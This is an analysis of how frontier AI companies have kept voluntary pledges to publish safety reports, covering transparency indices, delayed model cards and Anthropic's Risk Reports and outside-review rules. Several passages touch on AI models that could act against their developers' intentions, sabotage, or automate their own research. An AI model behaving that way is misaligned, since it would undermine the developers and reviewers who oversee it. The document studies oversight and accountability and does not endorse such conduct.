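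The study is also a limited guide to disclosure. Only a few of its 65 criteria concern openness, so Cohere can come last overall despite a fairly good provision on publication. The researchers read only the frameworks, not model cards, so a company could publish long system cards for years and still score badly because it had never promised to. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and published their reasons so that others could disagree. AI Lab Watch, which rated the companies on a wider range of evidence, put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead.

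The study's most important conclusion is that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what a company will do, judge whether its plans are adequate, or determine whether it has kept its word. The researchers concluded that the frameworks are better at helping companies learn than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

### Why companies kept the wording flexible

Critics had complained about vagueness before the deadline. In January 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), a paper from the testing organisation Apollo Research, collected the main criticisms of the first three frameworks. One was that outsiders could not verify the frameworks. For example, observers could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. The British government had recommended thresholds that several people with the same information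 would judge in the same way, which requires both clear wording and access to the information.

The companies' usual explanation is that the science is young. Anthropic wrote that it could not anticipate which safeguards would suit models far beyond the current frontier. Microsoft chose thresholds described in words over numerical ones because they offered "important flexibility" while understanding of the risks was still developing. It expected scientific advances to add some requirements and remove others. Cohere left out risks from autonomous AI, arguing that research on them lacked mature methods and clear theories of how the harm would happen.

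Competition is another reason. Stelling and colleagues report the Frontier Model Forum's argument that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals went ahead with weaker safeguards. Companies also have a legal motive, though they are less likely to mention it. Detailed commitments can create liability because they make it easier to show that a company broke one. The SaferAI researchers accept this but regard it as the point of having a framework.

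The scientific argument is strong for thresholds and safeguards. A company that committed in 2025 to a particular defence against misuse might find a year later that it did not work, and it would be foolish to hold the company to it. The argument is much weaker for disclosure, because a company knows its results once it has tested a model. Microsoft could have promised to publish each model's rating before and after safeguards, on the day of release, without predicting how it would protect models it had yet to build.

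Security and commercial secrecy are better reasons for caution about publishing, and they justify withholding particular details, such as the prompts that got past a safeguard. Microsoft showed that a company can state its grounds for withholding in one sentence. Security and secrecy do not explain why so many of the frameworks have no publication date, or why none of the companies promised to say when it had left something out.

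## Did companies publish the reports they had promised?

Nearly all the companies that signed the White House pledge published something about their main model. They were much more willing to describe what a model could do than to publish the results of their safety tests. Some of the most important reports also came out weeks after the public had started using the model. That does not break the pledge as written, which sets no deadline.

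### Sixteen companies and seven items

Wang and colleagues did the most thorough check, scoring the sixteen signatories on public documents issued up to 31 December 2024. They chose one flagship product per company and awarded a point for each of the seven reporting items that the company's documents covered. Only the company's own publications counted, not leaks, press reports or outside analyses. The team read each company's model cards, technical reports and policies, then used an automated search to find anything it had missed.

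The companies earned, on average, 64 per cent of the points for reporting. They scored higher on only one of the eight commitments, marking AI-generated content (92 per cent), where many got full marks automatically because their flagship models produce no audio or images.

| Company | Product scored | Reporting score | Items missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 100% | None |
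| Amazon | Nova | 86% | Adversarial testing |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 | 86% | Adversarial testing |
| IBM | Granite 3.0 | 86% | Safety evaluations |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | 86% | Safety evaluations |
| Cohere | Command R+ | 71% | Safety evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 | 71% | Societal risks, adversarial testing |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | 71% | Safety evaluations, societal risks |
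| OpenAI | o1 | 71% | Limitations, appropriate uses |
| Salesforce | xGen | 57% | Safety evaluations, societal risks, adversarial testing |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 57% | Safety evaluations, societal risks, adversarial testing |
| Adobe | Firefly Image 3 | 43% | Appropriate uses, safety evaluations, societal risks, adversarial testing |
| Inflection | Inflection 3.0 | 43% | Appropriate uses, safety evaluations, societal risks, adversarial testing |
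| Palantir | AIP | 43% | Limitations, safety evaluations, societal risks, adversarial testing |
| Scale AI | Donovan | 43% | Limitations, safety evaluations, societal risks, adversarial testing |
| Apple | Apple Intelligence models | 14% | Everything except capabilities |

All sixteen companies reported capabilities, and all but Apple reported inappropriate uses. Twelve described limitations and twelve described appropriate uses. Only seven discussed societal risks, five reported safety evaluations that met the team's standard, and five published the results of adversarial testing. The companies earned 55 of the 64 points available for capabilities, limitations and uses, but 17 of the 48 for risks and tests.

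Commercial incentives explain much of this. Wang and colleagues note that the market rewards companies for describing what their models can do. A list of forbidden uses also protects a company if a customer misbehaves. Companies have no comparable incentive to publish the attacks that worked on their models, so the pledge mattered most for the items they were least likely to publish without it.

Several companies described their adversarial testing without giving the results. Amazon listed human, automated, internal and external red-teaming of Nova, Google mentioned three types of external testing of Gemini but not what the testers found, and Apple explained its manual and automatic methods. The pledge explicitly asks for adversarial testing results, so these omissions are among the clearest shortfalls in the study.

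OpenAI had the highest overall score across the eight commitments, at 83 per cent, but it missed two of the easier reporting items. Its system card for o1 discussed several safety problems but did not, in the team's view, describe the model's limitations comprehensively. Its usage policies listed what customers must not do with its models but not what the models were good for. OpenAI did publish its safety evaluations and adversarial testing results, which are harder to produce and matter more to anyone worried about severe risks. The score does not reflect these differences because it counts every item equally.

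The companies that signed in July 2023 earned 76 per cent of the reporting points, against 61 per cent for those that signed in September. The gap was wider across all eight commitments, with averages of 69 and 45 per cent. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish before the cutoff. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for what the July companies already did, which is consistent with some of them having published system cards before they signed.

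### What a point is worth

A company earned a point if a document existed and covered the subject, largely regardless of the document's quality. Google earned its point for limitations with a short section at the end of a technical report, and Cohere earned the same point by listing the languages its model supports. Palantir earned its point for inappropriate uses with product terms and conditions that prohibit illegal and improper use. A customer deciding whether to rely on one of these systems would learn much more from some of these documents than from others.

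Anthropic's perfect score needs a similar qualification. The team scored the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but found its limitations and its intended and unintended uses described in the model card for Claude 3, an earlier generation. The newer material was in an addendum. This sensibly avoids repetition if the old text still applies, but a reader has to find both documents and assume that the new model has the same weaknesses as the old one.

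Wang and colleagues scored safety evaluations more strictly than the pledge was worded. Companies had promised to report "the safety evaluations conducted", but they got the point only for evaluations of severe risks, such as weapons or child safety, and not for tests of toxicity and bias alone. IBM and Nvidia published safety results but did not get the point because they included none on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cohere and Apple also published some safety tests and did not get it. If any published safety evaluation had counted, nine companies would have met this item instead of five, and IBM and Nvidia would have matched Anthropic's 100 per cent.

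There is a reasonable case for the stricter rule, since the pledge explicitly mentions dangerous capabilities and the first White House commitment commits companies to testing for weapons risks. But a company that never ran such a test has broken its promise to test rather than its promise to report. The difference matters when someone accuses a company of hiding results.

The study also cannot show whether companies reported on every model they should have. The pledge covers all significant new releases within scope, but Wang and colleagues looked at only one product per company. For Google that was Gemini 1.0, announced in December 2023, a year before the cutoff. The team also did not consider when reports came out, so a company that published a full report six months after launch would have scored 100 per cent.

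A missing point also doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke its promise. The July scope rule clearly covers only one of the July group's seven products, o1. Wang and colleagues chose flagship products partly because the September rule refers to each company's most advanced model, and they measured companies against the spirit of the pledge more than its exact terms.

### Two newer indices

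*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 questions about their openness, on topics ranging from training data to their models' effects on the economy. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both this index and the study of the White House commitments, so the two are not fully independent.

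The fall in scores does not by itself show that reporting got worse. Between the two editions, the team rewrote many of the questions and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. In 2024, all fourteen companies it scored submitted their own reports, often with information they had never published. In 2025, seven companies did so, and the team assembled the evidence for the other six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

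Even so, some of the drops are too large to explain easily by changes in method. Meta lost 29 points, about half its score, and Mistral lost 37, more than two-thirds. Wan and colleagues also found cases where a company no longer disclosed something it once had.

The index's questions on model reports are more useful than its totals. One is whether the developer evaluated the model's risks before release and disclosed them "concurrent with release", a question of timing that the White House study did not cover. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks but often say little about their methods. Outsiders usually can't reproduce the tests, and only some companies let third parties evaluate a model before release.

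No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. If a model has seen the questions during training, its score partly reflects what it has memorised, so the published result can mislead readers. Neither pledge requires companies to warn readers about this.

xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 out of 100 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, neither shares any information about its models' risks or how it reduces them. The team scored xAI on Grok 3, so this finding does not cover what the company later published about Grok 4.

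The ranking gives little evidence that signing a pledge makes a company transparent. IBM came first with a score of 95 and had signed both pledges, but the next two, Writer and AI21 Labs, had signed neither. All three mostly sell to businesses, which may ask more questions than consumers do. The largest developers that signed both pledges (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

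IBM was the most open company in the index about its model, but it had published only a summary of its existing governance practices, not the framework for severe risks that the Seoul signatories had promised.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Two of the areas, risk assessment and information sharing, are relevant to the pledges. Risk assessment covers the tests companies carried out on their flagship models.

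| Company | Pledges signed | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Both | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | Both | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Both (as Google) | C+ | B- |
| Meta | Both | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | Seoul | D- | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Seoul | F | D |
| Mistral | Seoul | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Neither | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Neither | F | D- |

Here the companies that signed the White House pledge do better than the others, and those that signed only at Seoul do about as well as those that signed nothing. This is weak evidence that the pledge caused the difference, because there are only nine companies, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have the longest record of publishing system cards and the largest safety teams.

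The information-sharing grade is a poor measure of model reports. Only one of its ten indicators concerns the Seoul commitments, and none concerns the White House commitments. Others cover a company's stance on regulation, its participation in the institute's own survey, and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. A company could publish excellent system cards and still lose marks because it disagreed with the institute about policy. The risk-assessment grade is more relevant, since it depends on dangerous-capability tests, how hard testers tried to draw out a model's abilities, and outside testing before release. None of the nine companies scored above C+ on risk assessment.

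Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding. The retreat it described was from promises to pause development, not from publishing model reports. The institute criticised Anthropic for weakening its promise to pause, but in the same edition credited the company with continuous, industry-leading transparency.

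### How companies describe their own record

To find out how a company had kept its White House commitments, people usually had to ask. On the first anniversary of the commitments, MIT Technology Review contacted the seven original signatories, and all but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues note that the magazine found evidence of progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on public reporting. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, also wrote to signatories to ask for written statements of the specific actions they had taken, for a report it planned to publish that February.

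Eight companies have discussed how their own conduct relates to the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of their claims. Meta said it had kept the commitment on information sharing by publishing material on its models' abilities and limits. The researchers credited this as public reporting, but counted information sharing only when companies exchanged information that was not already public. Salesforce cited a programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but did not say whether it covered the company's AI systems.

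These disagreements matter because a company can use one document for several promises. Meta's model card did help fulfill its reporting pledge, but the card was also used for the information-sharing commitment, which had no separate document.

Wang and colleagues singled out Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments as a good example of a self-report. The page lists the company's activities under headings such as risk assessment and public reporting, and names the commitments each activity relates to. In the version of 23 July 2026, Anthropic says it publishes a model card, system card or addendum "with each new model family release". The cards cover capabilities, known limitations, the results of safety evaluations and red-teaming, and some information on training.

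This is better on timing than the White House wording, because "with" ties the document to the release. It is less clear about which models it covers, because a company can significantly improve a model without starting a new family. The description of the cards also leaves out two of the pledge's items, societal risks and appropriate uses, although Anthropic covers intended uses in other guidance and says it studies discrimination and other societal effects.

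Anthropic also goes beyond the reporting pledge by publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it explains how dangerous it considers its systems and why it has decided to keep developing and deploying them. It sends these reports to its board and says that independent outsiders review them. Risk Reports add the company's reasoning about what the test results in each system's model card mean, which is close to the transparency about implementation that the Seoul signatories promised.

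Other parts of the page are of little use as evidence. Under risk assessment, Anthropic lists nine techniques that it "may employ", so a reader cannot tell which ones it used on a given model. That model's system card is the place to check. Wang and colleagues praised the page for showing how the company connects its actions to its promises, but said this did not establish that the actions were sufficient.

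The notes beneath each heading cite the Seoul commitments, the Group of Seven's code of conduct for AI developers and several other agreements, but not the 2023 White House commitments. One section does cite a later White House pledge on sexual abuse imagery. Anyone checking the 2023 reporting pledge therefore has to match Anthropic's activities to the pledge's terms without help from the notes. The omission does not mean that Anthropic has withdrawn from the 2023 commitments.

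### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the word "experimental"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, even though it introduced the model as its most intelligent and both White House scope rules cover it. The dispute over this release is a better test of the reporting pledge than any average, because the model was so clearly important.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model for subscribers and developers, and opens it to free users within days |
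| April | Fortune reports that the safety report is missing and cites Google's public promises |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card |
| 28 April | Google publishes a fuller version |
| 17 June | Google declares the model generally available and publishes a longer technical report |
| Late August | PauseAI publishes the open letter from 60 British lawmakers |

Google said in the spring that the release was experimental. It wanted to gather users' feedback and improve the model, and it planned to publish a model card when the finished version came out. This reasoning has some merit, because a report on a model that the company expects to change may soon be out of date, and a careful report on the final version would be useful to more people for longer.

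But the pledge refers to "public releases", and a model that anyone could use free of charge seems to be one. The people using Gemini 2.5 Pro faced the same risks whether or not Google called it experimental. If that label were enough to postpone a report, a company could postpone it indefinitely by keeping the label. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent a total of twelve weeks in its experimental and preview phases.

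Google did not hold to its own position, because it published the model card two months before it declared the model generally available. This suggests it could have written one earlier.

Whether the pledge applies depends on who can use the model. If Google had given the model only to a few hundred testers who had agreed to report problems, "experimental" would have described how it restricted access, and the pledge would not yet have applied.

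Whether Google broke the White House pledge depends on the report's timing and content. A report published after 22 days was late only by the standard of what users needed. The case against Google is stronger on content. According to TIME, detailed information on safety tests took over a month to appear, which implies that the model card of 16 April was inadequate. Google arguably did not publish the report it had promised until 28 April.

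The lawmakers, who relied on the Seoul commitments instead, asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it and to set a timetable for its future safety reports. Both pledges are vaguest on these two points, so the lawmakers were in effect asking Google to fill the gaps itself. Google DeepMind told TIME that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks by Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

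That reply does not address the lawmakers' objection, which was to what Google published and when. A company can test a model thoroughly without telling the public anything. The Seoul pledge includes a promise to explain the part that outsiders play, and outside testing counts toward that promise only once the company explains it.

### GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025, during the argument about Gemini, without publishing a system card. The company said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need a separate one.

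OpenAI was right under the White House pledge, because GPT-4.1 falls outside both of the pledge's scope rules unless the "current industry frontier" is fixed at July 2023. GPT-4.1 also falls outside the Seoul definition.

The GPT-4.1 case is a better argument against the rule than against OpenAI. Businesses were going to build products on the model, and they needed to know how it behaved whether or not it was the most capable one available. A cheaper model can also reach more people than a stronger one. In mid-May, when OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it launched a web page of safety results, including the model's scores on harmful content and resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards. The page gave users some of what a system card would have contained, a month after the model's first release, though the pledge did not require it.

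xAI's Grok 4 is the reverse. The company released it on 9 July 2025, called it the most intelligent model in the world, and published no safety report with it. Researchers at rival companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, criticised xAI in public for this. A model card followed on 20 August, six weeks after the release.

xAI described Grok 4 as a frontier model, and a company that had signed the White House pledge would have been committed to publishing a report on such a model. xAI had never signed that pledge, and neither its Seoul promises nor its February 2025 draft framework set a date for publishing test results.

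xAI, which released the strongest model without any safety report, had also made the loosest promise to publish one. It took nearly twice as long as Google to produce a first document, but Google faced the stronger charge of breaking its word because it had promised more. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute still found large gaps in xAI's testing, including the absence of any data on whether its models could automate AI research.

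The three cases also suggest that outside pressure can work, since each company published something within six weeks of the first complaints. Google and xAI were probably already working on their documents, so the criticism may have affected only when they published, but neither pledge gave anyone a more formal way to demand a report.

### Models that only some customers can use

The Future of Life Institute reports that by 2026 some systems had crossed thresholds that their developers considered too consequential for an unrestricted release. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, to a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

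The White House pledge covers only "public releases", so it does not clearly apply to a restricted release like this one, in which dozens of organisations were using the model but the public was not. The pledge therefore leaves out some of the models that outsiders have most reason to want information about. Restricting a release may protect the public from misuse, but people could still be harmed by what the chosen organisations do with the model, or by its theft. The Seoul commitments cover more because they apply throughout a model's life.

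Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public in June 2026 and published a system card that month covering both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within days of the release, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5 under an export-control directive, citing national security. The public could therefore read the system card but, for the time being, could not use the model.

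Staged access makes it harder to say when a report is due. A company may give a few partners access first, then paying customers, and finally everyone, with different safeguards at each stage. The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that the sensible due date is the first day ordinary users can get the model. The table applies that rule to the releases discussed above.

| Model | First public access | First safety report | Gap | Did the White House pledge require a report? |
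|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Short model card, 16 April 2025; fuller version, 28 April | 22 days; 34 days for the fuller version | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025, for developers | No system card; some safety results online in mid-May 2025 | About a month | No, on the usual reading |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | Model card, 20 August 2025 | 42 days | No; xAI had not signed |
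| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | System card, June 2026 | Same month | Yes, if it was more powerful than any model then released |

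## Have later frameworks gone above or below the pledged minimum?

Companies have kept rewriting their safety frameworks since the French summit, and some disclosure terms have become stronger and others weaker. Anthropic now promises to publish its reasoning about risk, including for some models it has not released, which neither pledge clearly requires. But it publishes its main new report on a schedule, so a new model can reach the public between reports. OpenAI added its first public disclosure term in April 2025. In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind still made no promise to publish anything about individual models.

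The table compares these terms with the pledged minimum. Anthropic's column describes version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The other two columns describe 2025 frameworks, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have revised since.

| | Pledged minimum | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report? | A significant new public release within scope | The calendar; a much more capable public model; a riskier internal model | A major deployment | A model that passes a threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |
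| What does it contain? | Safety evaluations, limitations, societal risks, results of adversarial testing | Threats, test results, safeguards, remaining risk, and why the benefits justify it | Scope of testing, results for each tracked risk, reasons for deploying | Information for governments; nothing promised to the public |
| When does it appear? | No deadline | Every three to six months; within 30 days of finding that an internal model is riskier | No fixed date | No fixed date |
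| What may the company withhold? | Dangerous-capability evaluations; under Seoul, also details that raise risk or reveal commercial secrets | Legal, proprietary, dangerous or private material, with notice of each redaction | Material sensitive for safety or intellectual property | Anything it thinks would not help the development of safe AI |
| Who checks it? | Nobody, though the company must explain any part outsiders play | Outside reviewers in defined cases; a yearly review of procedure | Outside testers, where OpenAI thinks a model warrants them | Optional outside advice on safeguards |

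### What goes into a Risk Report

Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in version 3.0 of its policy, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. In earlier versions it had promised to keep the risks from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer stops development while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations by itself.

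Anthropic loosened its promises about safeguards, then promised to explain its decisions more fully. In each Risk Report, it describes the catastrophic threats it has assessed, each model's test results, the safeguards in place and how well they work. It then estimates the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it.

Each Anthropic report must also cover important cases in which the company's safeguards changed or lapsed since the previous report, along with any safety goals it missed. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and defends its own conduct partly by pointing to rivals' models, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it did to warn the public. If this argument plays a major role in its decision to go ahead, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must approve the report.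 Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it.

This is much closer to what commitment VII calls for than anything in the frameworks written for the Seoul deadline. It is narrower than the White House reporting pledge in one respect, because Anthropic limits the policy to catastrophic risks and leaves out fairness and bias. The policy also has no threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. The company assesses that risk in a separate document written mainly for regulators.

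### Models that only the company uses

Unlike the White House pledge, Anthropic's policy applies to some models that only its own staff use. A Risk Report must cover an internal model if Anthropic has concluded that the model could pose much greater risks than earlier ones, either by acting against its developers' intentions or by automating research. At a minimum, the report must cover any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

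If Anthropic reaches that conclusion between reports, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of reaching it, however long staff have already been using the model. For example, if researchers began using a new model in July and the company decided in September that it was significantly riskier, Anthropic could publish the analysis in October, after three months of use, and still keep its promise.

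An internal model that was much better at designing biological weapons but no more autonomous would not trigger this rule. The omission matters because someone could steal such a model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on its coverage of unreleased models and discusses one, Model 2, alongside Mythos 5. Three months later, METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the investigation covered Model 2 and two newer unreleased models, the last of which finished training in September or October.

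METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, but both findings suggest faster progress. A company that reported only on public releases would leave out the models that speed up its work the most.

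### Where the promise of a system card now stands

Anthropic's first policy promised a model card for each significant new model, and version 2.0 kept cards among its basic safeguards. Version 3.4 does not promise to publish system cards, though it mentions them several times, for example to explain that Risk Reports, unlike the cards, will not come out with each release.

The promise now appears on Anthropic's web page about its voluntary commitments, where the company says it publishes a card or an addendum with each new model family. The page describes what the company does, and it is easier to change than the policy. Anthropic's Board has to approve changes to the policy and the company has to record them in a change log, but neither rule applies to the web page.

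Anthropic continued the practice in November 2026, when it released a system card with Claude Mythos 5.2, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The company therefore currently does more than it has promised in writing, but readers benefit only as long as that continues.

The policy still ties publication to release in one case. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has already analysed in public. This resembles the September White House rule without its loophole for companies that keep their strongest model private, because Anthropic compares a new model only with models it has analysed publicly.

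A cheaper model that is less capable than the company's best would still need no analysis. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released without a system card, was such a model. If Anthropic released a similar one, its users would depend on the web page's promise and on whether Anthropic counted the model as a new family.

Shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic committed at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's abilities. It explained that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement had become more subjective than it would like. It published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, two weeks before it adopted the calendar.

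### Notice of what is missing

Anthropic lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as reasons for removing material from the public version of a Risk Report, and says its reasons are not limited to these. The list is wider than the exception clause in the Seoul commitments and has no test that weighs secrecy against the benefit to society.

Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to give a brief reason for it. Neither pledge includes this commitment, although readers have no reason to ask about a redaction they can't see. Anthropic added the commitment in July 2026, noting that its previous Risk Report already met it.

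Anthropic asks outside reviewers of the report to judge whether its redactions reasonably balance its own interests against society's interest in transparency, and whether it has removed anything that bears on their disagreements with the company. The Seoul signatories also promised to weigh these interests, but the pledge left each company to do so alone.

Employees are another check, since Anthropic expects staff who have read the full report to object if the public version is misleading. Until July, all employees with regular security clearance could read the unredacted report. Version 3.4 guarantees that access to at least 200 people, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information was important to its risk assessments but too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That concern is reasonable, but the change leaves fewer people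 able to spot a misleading omission.

### When outsiders must review a report

Anthropic says it will "work toward" outside review and calls the present arrangement an experiment. A review is compulsory only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research) and the report's redactions are so significant that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand a review in other cases, but that review may be private.

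The second condition makes some sense, because outside experts can check a report if the company has published nearly all of it. The first is harder to defend, because a heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold needs no outside review, although the public would learn as little from it as from an equally redacted report on a model above the threshold.

When a review does take place, the terms are strong on paper. Reviewers and their managers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the reviewer. Reviewers see the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights. They may publish anything except confidential information, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review. When SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks in 2025, none had promised outsiders this kind of freedom.

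METR tried out something close to this arrangement on the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but disagreed on another point, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive internal data, so METR's disagreement was better informed than outsiders' usually are.

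Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from METR's review, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR as reporting that redactions in its wider investigation removed some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted the criticism. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and he conceded that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster. The second reason is serious, since faster progress elsewhere would add to the danger METR was investigating.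 But the public still has to trust METR's judgement, rather than Anthropic's, on the points that matter most.

### How the threshold moved

The research threshold determines when outside review becomes compulsory, so its definition is part of the disclosure terms. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. In April 2026, version 3.1 defined dramatic acceleration as at least double the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. In July, Anthropic added that progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate it had seen before AI contributed much.

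Suppose models have been improving by 10 points a year on some index, and that without AI's help progress would now slow to 5. If AI keeps the pace at 10, it has doubled what the rate would otherwise be, and the April wording could count this as crossing the threshold. The July wording would not, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace would not be a sign of that. The argument is sensible, but the change also made mandatory outside review less likely.

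Anthropic reported crossing the threshold anyway, four months later. In a stock market filing dated 2 November 2026, ahead of its planned listing, it said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The Romanian technology site Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* gives the same dates, citing Gizmodo. Yet in the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not think this model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

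Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic defines "highly capable" as a property of a model, so it could argue that the company has crossed the threshold though none of its models has, and that outside review is not yet required. The better reading is that the duty now applies. Anthropic wrote that the threshold is meant to reflect its definition of a highly capable model, and its summary of plans for this threshold includes review by at least one outside party, with no condition about redactions. But Anthropic also notes that the summary creates no separate commitments, so the point remains arguable.

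### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. The 2023 version had reserved test results for the Board and staff. In the revision, OpenAI promised to publish information on major deployments, including its test results in each tracked category of severe risk and its reasons for deploying the model. If a model passed the "High" threshold, OpenAI would also describe its safeguards.

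The promise to give reasons goes beyond the White House pledge, which covers findings but not the reasoning behind a release. OpenAI stayed close to the pledge on scope, since its "major" is as vague as the pledge's "significant" and the company decides which deployments qualify. Because the term applies to deployments, a powerful model that OpenAI used only for its own research would apparently need no public report. Anthropic's terms are clearly stronger on this point.

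Google DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025 and again that September. The September version extended the company's internal safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. The company recognised the same danger as Anthropic but did not promise to publish the reviews, and its main disclosure term still covered only disclosure to governments.

Google's promise to publish model cards therefore rests on the two pledges and its own past practice. Neither 2025 framework would have settled the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

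### More informative terms that a company can change alone

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI researchers welcomed Risk Reports and the new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety goals, as valuable for transparency. They added that both still depend largely on what Anthropic reports about itself, and worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewritten safety policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

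In its Roadmap, Anthropic set a goal in February 2026 of finding ways past its own safeguards against biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It gave itself until 1 January 2027 and said it had moderate confidence of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. This openness lets outsiders see the goal, the date and the claimed result, though Anthropic judged the result itself.

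Anthropic now promises to disclose less about its own breaches than it once did. In 2024 it voluntarily published a few cases in which it had fallen short of its policy, including one round of evaluations finished three days late and others that omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In May 2025 it promised to release such information periodically. Under version 3.4 of the policy, it must promptly tell the Board about a confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk, but it only "may" tell the public. Risk Reports must cover important departures from the safeguards Anthropic has described, but they might omit a procedural breach that didn't affect those safeguards.

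Anthropic issued five versions of the policy in under five months. Most of the changes to disclosure added something, as the table shows.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Effect on disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Introduces Risk Reports and the Roadmap |
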